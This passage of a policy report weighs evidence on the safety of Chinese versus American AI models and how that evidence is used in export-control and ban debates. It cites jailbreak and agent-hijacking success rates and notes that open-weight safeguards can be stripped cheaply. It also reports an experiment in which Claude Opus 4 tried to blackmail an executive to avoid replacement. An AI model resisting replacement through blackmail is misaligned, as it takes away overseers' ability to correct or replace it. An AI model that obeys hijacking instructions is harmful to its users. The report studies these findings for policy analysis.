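| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models tested, American ones took the top seven places and also the bottom two, which went to Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were also among the worst. A headline could therefore have presented American models as either the best or the worst. Faisal's headline compared companies instead, which fits the results better, but even the company is only a rough guide to how a model scored, since Google's models in the table are 55 points apart.

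Gray Swan's attack results show a similar spread, though they measure a different problem from cheating. In its November 2026 competition, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the lowest rate among 24 models, and in 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the highest. Both models are American, as were the most and least resistant models in the hijacking competition.

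Nvidia's poor results suggest that openness may account for some of the apparent national difference. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, notes that China has embraced open-weight models. All the Chinese models that CAISI evaluated were open-weight or about to become so, while nearly all the American ones were closed, so a gap between the two groups can't show whether country or openness caused it. Testing closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's Doubao would help to separate the effects of country and openness, but CAISI's evaluations do not cover them.

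Money is another possible explanation. Hartford attributes DeepSeek's weakness to spending less on safety training and calls it "a resource issue", but gives no figures. Budget alone explains the results poorly. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, but its GLM-5.2 resisted the public attacks well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the hijacking competition, although Google is one of the richest companies in the world.

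Capability doesn't explain much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between science scores and resistance to hijacking, which could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). They concluded that model family and the developer's training methods matter more. This suggests comparing developers, and it fits the difference between DeepSeek and Z.ai.

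To isolate the effect of nationality, a tester would have to compare open and closed models from several developers in each country, and run every model with and without its provider's filters. None of the comparisons so far comes close to this.

### Which findings survive

| Finding | Does it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak | Yes | Several testers found it, and DeepSeek's own service did no better than bare weights |
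| DeepSeek's agents are easier to hijack than OpenAI's and Anthropic's | Yes | But the result does not extend to all American models |
| GLM-5.2 gives more help with sensitive biology than American models | In part | It holds for people who host the model themselves, but filters may explain some of the gap |
| GLM-5.2 resists public hijacking attacks | Provisionally | It may have recognised the simulation |
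| V4 Pro was about eight months behind | Roughly | The lag also appears on a public hacking benchmark, but its size depends on which tests CAISI includes |
| DeepSeek costs more than comparable American models | No | Price cuts probably reversed it within weeks, and V4 Pro was usually cheaper |
| Chinese models lean towards Beijing's positions | Yes | A Chinese university found the same, though language matters about as much as the developer's country |
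| Chinese AI is less safe than American AI | No | American models range from the best to the worst, and most comparisons mix nationality with openness |

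## How are the results used to argue for export controls?

Since early 2025, several advocates of tighter chip controls have mentioned how readily DeepSeek's models comply with malicious requests. A full argument from that finding to export controls has four steps:

1. Chinese models lack safeguards.
2. More computing power would make these models more dangerous.
3. Export controls limit China's computing power.
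4. Export controls therefore reduce the danger.

Few advocates set out all four. They usually use the safety score to support another point, or mention it alongside an argument for controls that would be just as strong without it.

### What the advocates cited

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued for export controls without citing any safety score. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep the chips from China.

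The argument in Amodei's essay doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous requests. An army can train its own models to obey orders, so the military threat would be the same even if DeepSeek's chatbot refused every question about explosives. Soon after the essay, Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had done badly on Anthropic's bioweapons test, but the essay's argument doesn't rely on that result.

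In March 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic used R1's answers about biological weapons to argue that the government should be able to test new models quickly, whether foreign or American. It asked for stronger export controls separately, without citing any safety result. Among other things, it wanted the government to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia introduced for China in 2024, and to review more of the smaller chip orders from countries where smuggling was a risk. Buyers there could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence.

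OpenAI's vice president of global affairs wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and linked to Cisco's test of R1 (Lehane, 2025). Lehane called this "a reflection of how the CCP views violations of American IP rights". But Cisco measured how often a program could jailbreak R1, which is not evidence of the party's views. In the same test, 43 of the 50 attacks succeeded against OpenAI's own GPT-4o, which is likewise not evidence of the US government's views. Lehane did not use the test when discussing export controls, for which OpenAI proposed sorting countries into three tiers by their commitment to democratic AI and their record of letting chips leak to China.

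The Decoder pointed out that neither company mentioned the threat that open models like R1 pose to its own business. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, raised a similar concern about American laboratories that warn of risk while cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage. These conflicts of interest are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't make the claims false. Chip controls would also do nothing about models that are already free to download.

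The House Select Committee on the CCP put export controls first among the recommendations in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek. For chip controls, the committee relied on evidence about hardware, including an estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. The report gives no jailbreak rate, and it cites Cisco's post about R1 only in a footnote about DeepSeek sending users' data to China. The closest thing to a safety score is the finding that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases.

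The committee recommended that the Commerce Department define AI models of concern partly by what they can do, such as helping to create weapons, as well as by the computation involved. Officials would need the results of dangerous-capability tests to apply that definition. The department later restricted two models directly, though both were American. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it temporarily disabled both models for everyone.

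### Clark's testimony

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark came closest to making the whole argument. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) claimed before the select committee in June that Chinese models lacked American safeguards. He then described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, working as an assistant at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Clark said of such risks that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". He immediately went on to his recommendations with the words "In light of this", and the first was to maintain and strengthen chip controls.

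The blackmail experiment weakly supports the contrast between the countries. It found a fault in an American model, and Clark added that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. He cited no evidence that Anthropic had fixed the problem or that a Chinese company couldn't fix it.

An addendum to the testimony has the refusal counts that Clark gave again in September, along with results for what the models could do:

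| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Earlier Claude model | Claude 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of another AI model | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Sonnet 3.6) | 200% (Opus 4) |
| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, score out of 100 | about 17 | about 22 | about 50 (Sonnet 3.7) | over 80 (Sonnet 4) |

Anthropic expected a model to refuse half of its bioweapons questions, a standard that one of its two models only just met. DeepSeek's R1-0528 fell well short. But it was also much less capable than the Claude models on most of the tests, so its weak safeguards mattered less. The exception was the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons, where R1 did better than the newest Claude models. Clark's argument therefore depends on a forecast that DeepSeek would become more capable and still neglect safeguards.

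In written questions after the hearing, Representative Haley Stevens asked how Congress could require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign models. Clark answered on 10 September. He gave the refusal counts and conceded that R1 created no materially new security risk, then recommended keeping DeepSeek from the infrastructure it needed to overtake American developers. After that, he proposed more testing by CAISI, which was closer to what Stevens had asked.

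### From CAISI's study to wider controls

A week after CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, used it in a brief to call for broader export controls. In the brief, *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), Jack Burnham covered the security flaws in one sentence and apparently confused two of CAISI's tests. Burnham described running malware and stealing passwords as requests from malicious users, whereas NIST had reported that agents did such things after an attacker hijacked them.

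The brief's case for controls depends on DeepSeek's capabilities. DeepSeek had improved a great deal despite the existing rules, so Burnham concluded that they were insufficient. He wanted the government to restrict exports of chip design software and critical minerals, and Congress to consider screening American investment in Chinese technology. Burnham could have made the same recommendations even if CAISI had found that DeepSeek's safeguards were excellent.

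Anthropic suggested a more direct link between safeguards and chips in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic argued that models trained on these exchanges were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so export controls would also limit distillation.

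That would connect the first and third steps of the argument, if it is right. But Anthropic gave no safety score for any of the models and no estimate of how many chips the copying took. Testers have documented DeepSeek's weak safeguards more thoroughly than any other company's, but DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for most of them.

### Do safeguards depend on chips?

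The argument's first step, that Chinese models lack safeguards, is well supported for DeepSeek but not for every Chinese developer. GLM-5.2 resisted public attacks fairly well. The claim must also hold for future models, because new chip controls mostly affect models that companies have yet to train, and companies can change their safeguards before they train those models.

Refusals also probably matter little once a developer has published a model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated in a November 2026 joint report with the select committee that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A model could therefore refuse every malicious request in CAISI's tests and still be useful to an attacker with that much money and some skill. Good refusals would still have some value because they would keep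 out less determined people, but the danger from more serious attackers comes from the model being capable and free to download.

The second step, that computing power makes models more dangerous, has better support. Models generally improve as developers spend more on training them. To illustrate, Amodei supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Much of hacking is coding, so a model that improves at coding will probably improve at hacking too. The relevant evidence for this step is dangerous-capability scores, not refusal scores.

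One objection is that safeguards are cheap compared with training, so a chip shortage doesn't explain their absence and wouldn't fix it. None of the advocates gives a price for refusal training, but the cost of other training is a rough guide. The final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million by DeepSeek's figures, according to CSIS. Amodei thought that training V3 to reason, which produced R1, had probably been very cheap. Teaching a model to refuse is presumably easier. DeepSeek could almost certainly have afforded better refusals, but it seems to have had other priorities.

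A provider has to run filters on every request, so a company short of chips might use its computing power to answer customers instead. Export controls could therefore make the safeguards on Chinese services slightly worse, though nobody in this debate has shown that this happened.

### How much do controls slow China down?

The early controls did not limit China's computing power very well. CSIS explains that Nvidia made a legal version of its A100 chip by blowing fuses, which slowed the chip's connections to other chips without reducing its processing power. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rules weren't working, but it didn't change them until October 2023. In the meantime, Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and the H800, the chip DeepSeek says it used to train V3.

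Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is supposed to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the United States would have twelve times China's computing power in 2027, rather than six times, if it closed off remote access and smuggling and withdrew licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

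A simple calculation turns such ratios into time. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the requirement was falling fourfold a year, which means halving every six months. If both countries know the same algorithms and one has R times the computing power of the other, the second country reaches a given capability later by

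delay = T × log₂(R),

where T is the halving time. Doubling R adds one T, so strict enforcement would put China another six to eight months behind.

That is only a rough guide. The same formula implies that a sixfold advantage puts China 16 to 21 months behind, but CAISI's overall estimates for 2026 were six to eight months. Distillation may explain some of the difference. A country's total computing power is also a poor measure of how much goes into its best model, because companies use much of it to serve customers.

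Whether a delay reduces risk depends on what people do with the time. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's latest model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If controls had stretched those five months to a year, defenders would have had seven more months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download such a model. Controls would have to work before the release because, as Khawam points out, developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

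This seems a better safety argument for chip controls than one about refusals. It relies on hacking scores and release dates, so it would apply even if Z.ai's model were excellent at refusing harmful requests. Yet none of the five headings in the committees' recommendations mentions chips. The headings cover building an American alternative, tracking the use of Chinese models, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation and setting rules with allies.

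### The objection that controls backfire

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) accepts that the controls leave Chinese engineers with less computing power, but suggests that this may be speeding up China's AI. If so, the fourth step of the argument doesn't follow from the third. Published nine days after R1's release, the commentary argues that scarcity fosters innovation. DeepSeek's engineers couldn't just add more advanced chips, so they found ways to train good models with fewer. When China eventually makes its own advanced chips, it will have the efficient methods too. On this view, the United States would do better to invest at home and keep regulation light.

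There is some evidence that the controls shaped DeepSeek's methods. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with slow connections, the kind the first controls had left Chinese companies with.

RAND offers three replies. Companies everywhere, including American ones with plenty of chips, keep making AI more efficient. Scarcity also limits how many experiments a company can run, and therefore how many improvements it finds. Finally, controls take time to work, and DeepSeek had acquired 10,000 A100 chips before they began. RAND adds that if a lack of computing power produced better innovation, poorly equipped start-ups would be leading the field.

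The remark about start-ups is a little unfair to Brookings, whose argument requires only that scarcity led Chinese engineers to find some methods sooner than they otherwise would have. But those methods are less of a Chinese advantage than Brookings implies, because DeepSeek published many of them and American companies can apply them to far more chips. Amodei also doubted that DeepSeek had been especially short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

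Later evidence has weakened the Brookings argument further. Just Security concluded a year after R1 that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", citing the American companies' accusations of distillation. According to RAND, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint. Liang would benefit from an end to the embargo, but he is also well placed to know what constrains his company.

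### Two readings of "China lags"

Estimates of China's lag have been used to support opposite conclusions about export controls. In his September 2025 answers, Clark cited reports that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and said this showed that the controls worked. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives export controls as one reason Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* partly credits the controls for the American lead in computing power and urges the United States not to squander that lead.

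Others can take the same lag as a reason to relax. In November 2026 the chairmen of the two House committees rejected the assumption that Chinese models "remain safely six months behind", without naming anyone who held it. By September 2025, when Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates", the American government had already decided to license H20 sales to China. A dominant lead makes such sales look less risky, whether or not Lutnick had them in mind. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and others in the industry argued that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology, a strategy that makes sense only while Chinese chips are worse.

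A shrinking lag is just as flexible:

| | Reason to keep or tighten controls | Reason to loosen them |
|---|---|---|
| China is behind | The controls are working | The lead is safe, and China still needs American chips |
| China is catching up | The controls are too weak | The controls have failed or backfired |

FDD and Brookings drew the two conclusions in the bottom row from DeepSeek's progress. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic also called for tighter controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation.

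Estimates of the lag also differed. In early 2025 the select committee quoted an unnamed American AI executive who thought it was closer to three months than 18. Clark estimated six months, down from 18 before R1.

A more precise estimate of China's lag would not settle the dispute, because the effect of the export controls is the difference between the actual lag and the lag China would have had without them. CAISI measures only the actual lag. DeepSeek's reported failure with Huawei's chips is more informative than any estimate of the lag because it shows how the controls might cause a delay, but it is a single case, and Clark knew of it only from press reports.

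### Arguments that need no safety score

RAND and CSIS both argue for export controls without mentioning jailbreaks or refusals. RAND says newer models improve with more computing power, both in training and in use, so a company with more chips can run better models and test more ideas. It wanted the government to restrict the H20, a chip well suited to running models, and to act faster. Reports of a planned ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China appeared in July 2024, but the ban came only in December, which gave Chinese companies months to stockpile.

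CSIS thinks the success of export controls depends on stopping large-scale smuggling and on keeping Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. It considers both exceedingly difficult. Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. If Huawei succeeds, the controls will matter much less, even if Chinese models do badly on safety tests.

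The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Its explanation doesn't mention unsafe models either.

Another safety argument for controls doesn't depend on testing Chinese models. Rhodium Group attributes it to Anthropic and many of those who favour strict controls. They worry that AI systems that build their own successors without human help could be dangerous enough to justify slowing development. But they believe the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too, and they see chip controls as a way to slow China without its consent. Witnesses at the 2023 Senate hearing had treated Chinese competition as a reason not to pause, whereas here it is a reason to restrict chips so that a slowdown is possible. The argument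 works only if American companies then slow down, which export controls don't require.

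## How are the results used to argue for restricting Chinese models?

Governments can also restrict the use of Chinese models that already exist, and people argue for this on three different grounds:

- User data goes to China. This is true of DeepSeek's app, but not of a copy of the model that a company runs on its own servers.
- The Chinese government has power over the developer. This is equally true of all the developer's models, whoever runs them and however well they score.
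- The model does badly on safety tests. Testers have to show this for each model, and it could be true of an American model too.

### The bans on DeepSeek

Early in 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted DeepSeek's app. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes all four decisions to worries about how the app handled data. South Korea limited DeepSeek on government computers that February over concerns about data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

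In the United States, NASA and the Navy told employees not to use DeepSeek, citing national security. The executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia also moved to restrict it (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also keep other Chinese models off state devices, although the tests in the news at the time were of DeepSeek.

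Virginia's order is the clearest early example of a government citing safety tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* reports that the order mentioned possible Chinese government access to data, as well as studies that found unencrypted data transmission and vulnerability to jailbreaking. Jailbreaking is an odd reason to keep a chatbot off officials' computers, because there the ban would mostly prevent misuse by Virginia's own employees. Hijacking is a bigger threat to an office, but CAISI didn't publish its hijacking results for DeepSeek until September.

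In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. The government published the order in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists the department's reasons: DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to company systems, the service collects personal data, and researchers had found critical flaws in the iPhone app. The list does not include DeepSeek's jailbreak or hijacking scores, which the Commerce Department had published ten months before the order.

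The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The risk of sending data to China is a poor reason for that, since an American company can host the weights itself. DHS added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but much of the evidence that Bot Mutiny mentions, such as DeepSeek's privacy policy and the study of its iPhone app, concerns the company's own services. CAISI's hijacking results would have been a better reason, since local hosting doesn't prevent hijacking.

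Members of Congress have proposed bans that don't depend on scores. A Senate bill defines the banned application by its developer, DeepSeek's owner High-Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025) describes a broader bill from June 2025 that covers AI from any "foreign adversary". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, was still promoting his No Adversarial AI Act in October 2026. In *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), he called DeepSeek a tool to "spy, steal, and subvert export controls".

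There is a reasonable case for ignoring the scores, because a test covers one version of a model and a government with power over the developer could demand changes to the next. This is a strong argument against relying on a service that a Chinese company runs and can update at any time, but a weaker one against using downloaded weights, which the developer can no longer change.

Outside government, some advocates made more use of the tests, though not always accurately. In the CSIS essay, Matt Pearl, Julia Brock and Anoosh Kumar reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had blocked 86% of harmful prompts in Cisco's study and Google's Gemini 64%, but those figures are the attack success rates. GPT-4o had blocked 14% and Gemini 36%, so the gap between them and DeepSeek, which blocked none, was much smaller than the essay claimed. They went on to recommend banning DeepSeek under the law that Congress passed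 to deal with TikTok. That law is about foreign control of an app, so they could have made the same recommendation without Cisco's scores.

### Assessments within 72 hours

In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a more systematic case for government testing in *Red Lines* (2026). Daniel Remler, who wrote the report, had led AI diplomacy at the State Department. He argues that the government should measure what Chinese systems can do, not just how far they trail American ones. In his view, rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. He also argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyberattack by itself is a threat even if an American system is better at it.

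This is a good argument, and it avoids much of the confusion about "months behind". The report cites, for example, a virology test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on text-only questions, compared with a human average of 22.6%, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). But the report's summary relies on a relative figure, CAISI's finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as "their U.S. counterparts", meaning models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By the report's own reasoning, the more useful number would be how often the DeepSeek agents followed such instructions.

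*Red Lines* makes six recommendations, none of which is a ban. The first is that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese system's release. Huxiu says these assessments would cover jailbreaks and agent hijacking. When *Red Lines* came out, the department had published only three assessments, all weeks or months after release. The other recommendations include cybersecurity alerts, a classified testing programme, monthly meetings with allies, and best practices for cloud companies that host models from "untrusted third parties".

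Speed matters with open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights after release, but three days may not be enough to test them. In July CAISI and UK AISI published results for Kimi K3 a week after its release, but those covered only hacking. In three days, testers could probably run a set of ready-made jailbreaks. They would have more trouble developing new attacks for each model, the kind that separated GLM-5.2 from the closed American models. A quick assessment would therefore be most useful if the department published it as provisional and followed it with a fuller one.

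### Test, standardize, then restrict

Two months later, after the release of Kimi K3, Remler set out how testing could lead to restrictions. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes an immediate ban because users who have downloaded the weights would keep them, and because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

Remler wants the government to begin by testing Chinese models and publishing the results. According to the essay, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department's leaders left the results unpublished for months. NIST would next work with American developers on a standard for trustworthy models, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary. NIST can't force anyone to follow its standards, but other bodies can write them into contracts, as the Pentagon did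 with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information. Finally, the Commerce Department could use the results to decide which Chinese models to restrict, and for which uses. Remler estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models.

Such testing could fill a gap. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that the company has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, and leaves safety testing to the customer.

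Some of the essay's claims about existing results are too strong. It calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing the standard. But GLM-5.2, which CAISI had assessed a month earlier, had resisted public attacks fairly well, though it might well fail the standard because of its answers on biology and its help with exploits.

The essay also states that CAISI found political alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model across Mandarin, English, and other languages". CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking contradict this. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which was six months older. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's next three evaluations of Chinese models didn't report a narrative test, so they can't show a trend. One pair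 of models does fit the claim, as R1-0528 was more censored than the original R1. *Red Lines* also says that alignment is deepening with every new model, but this isn't independent support, because Remler wrote both.

A finding by the security company CrowdStrike suggests another way politics might affect safety. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts concerned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Just Security, which reports the finding, doesn't give the starting rate, and a 50% increase could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 40% to 60%.

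The finding doesn't show that anyone designed R1 to sabotage its users, because training a model to avoid certain subjects might also make it work less well when they come up. To support a restriction on Chinese models in particular, a tester would need to give the same coding tasks to American models and check whether unfamiliar but politically harmless details made the code worse. Still, the result is a good reason to vary the political content of security tests, because a test that never mentions Tibet or Taiwan would miss the problem.

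### The case for using Chinese models

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed concerns about Chinese models in an interview with Axios. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," Huang said, according to Just Security. Nvidia benefits when more companies run their own models, since they need chips to do it. But there is a sound technical argument for Huang's view. A company that runs the weights on its own servers keeps its data out of China and can inspect the model and train it further, and nobody in Beijing can alter or switch off that copy.

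Remler accepts all of this but thinks it isn't enough, because a locally hosted model still carries propaganda and is easy to hijack. How much these problems matter depends on how the model is used. A slanted account of Tiananmen Square would be a serious fault in a search engine or a school textbook, but would rarely come up in a chatbot that handles refunds. Hijacking matters more for an agent that can read email and send money than for a model that only summarises calls. A company can test for both problems in its own product, as it should with an American model.

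Local hosting also leaves some dependence on the developer. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. An American cloud provider could therefore have to negotiate with a Chinese company even if it runs the model on its own servers.

### The House report of November 2026

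On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its main argument is about control. In the foreword, the committees warn that AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing" and compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. On this view, a Chinese model's good performance adds to the danger because it encourages companies to depend on the model.

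The committees examined three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. It runs them on infrastructure in the United States.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding platform, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
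- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in more than trivial ways.

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid Chinese developers or kept commercial agreements with them, so the developers had little direct leverage over either company. DoorDash also told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. That would be much easier than replacing Huawei equipment on thousands of phone masts. The comparison with Huawei is stronger for products like Composer 2, whose customers may not know which model they depend on.

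The report uses safety tests mainly to show that the danger is growing. It says someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The original 95% is a fairly good score, but the committees worry about how cheaply an attacker can remove the safeguards. This is a result of publishing the weights, not of the developer's nationality. Yet the report's first group of recommendations is about building an American open-weight alternative. If that model were as good at hacking, an attacker could presumably strip its safeguards too, so the committees need to explain how an American developer would prevent this.

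The foreword also describes breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are better evidence that open-weight models can do harm than that American companies should be barred from using them, since banning Qwen at Airbnb wouldn't have stopped the attacker from using DeepSeek.

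The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and systematically evaluating Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The bars would be based on a model's origin, with a narrow waiver process that might take test results into account.

Until there is a good American open-weight model, a ban on Chinese models would leave many American users with only more expensive American ones. In the independent ranking that the committees cite, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the investigation also considered whether American users were being left to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

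### Would American models have to pass?

Few of the proposals would hold American and Chinese models to the same standard:

| Proposal | Would it apply to American models? |
|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act | No, it covers only models from foreign adversaries |
| CNAS's 72-hour assessments | No, they cover only Chinese systems |
| Just Security's testing standard | Yes |
| Just Security's proposed restrictions | No, they target Chinese developers |
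| House committees' inventory of the models inside a product | Probably |
| House committees' bars and evaluations | No, they cover only Chinese models |
| CSIS's proposal that other governments ban AI models that neglect safety | Yes, though the developer's country would also count |

Another bill, which advanced in Congress in September 2026, would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

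Remler argues for concentrating on Chinese models because American developers already test their models and publish extensive documentation, and until 2026 UK AISI's published work covered only American systems. More tests of Chinese models would correct that imbalance. But this argument only concerns where to spend a testing budget, and it doesn't explain why an American model that failed the same test should face no restriction.

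The Just Security essay comes closest to equal treatment, because any model that passed its standard would count as safe, "American or foreign". But the legal powers it proposes depend on which country has jurisdiction over the supplier. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, regardless of how well the software worked. The department's 2025 rule on connected vehicles covered technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A Chinese developer could therefore face a ban like Kaspersky's even if its model passed the tests, and neither power would apply to an American developer whose model failed.

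A standard applied equally to American and Chinese models would probably exclude DeepSeek's, but it could also admit some Chinese models and exclude some American ones. Suppose the government had allowed only agents that attackers hijacked in fewer than 5% of attempts in Gray Swan's competition. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, at 4.8%, would have passed, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, would have failed. Someone who still wanted to ban Kimi and allow Gemini would have to base the argument on Beijing's power over Moonshot, not on the hijacking scores.

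## How have Chinese officials, commentators and evaluators responded?

Chinese bloggers and officials have mostly answered American accusations about Chinese AI by questioning Washington's motives. They have seldom disputed specific safety scores, and Chinese researchers have published few tests that make American models look dangerous. The most detailed response came in autumn 2026, when two safety groups in Beijing tested DeepSeek's models and found that the safeguards had improved but still had serious gaps.

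### "AI safety" as a shield

In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had done worse than almost any other model on a bioweapons test. Several Chinese accounts translated the whole interview, including the parts on export controls and authoritarian governments. One translation on the messaging app WeChat later disappeared, but others stayed online.

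ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* collected reactions from bloggers and technology media. One WeChat author agreed that AI safety was important but warned against people "using 'AI safety' as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another called Amodei's double standards "astonishing" because he wanted to keep chips from China, criticised DeepSeek's safety and invited Chinese researchers to work in America.

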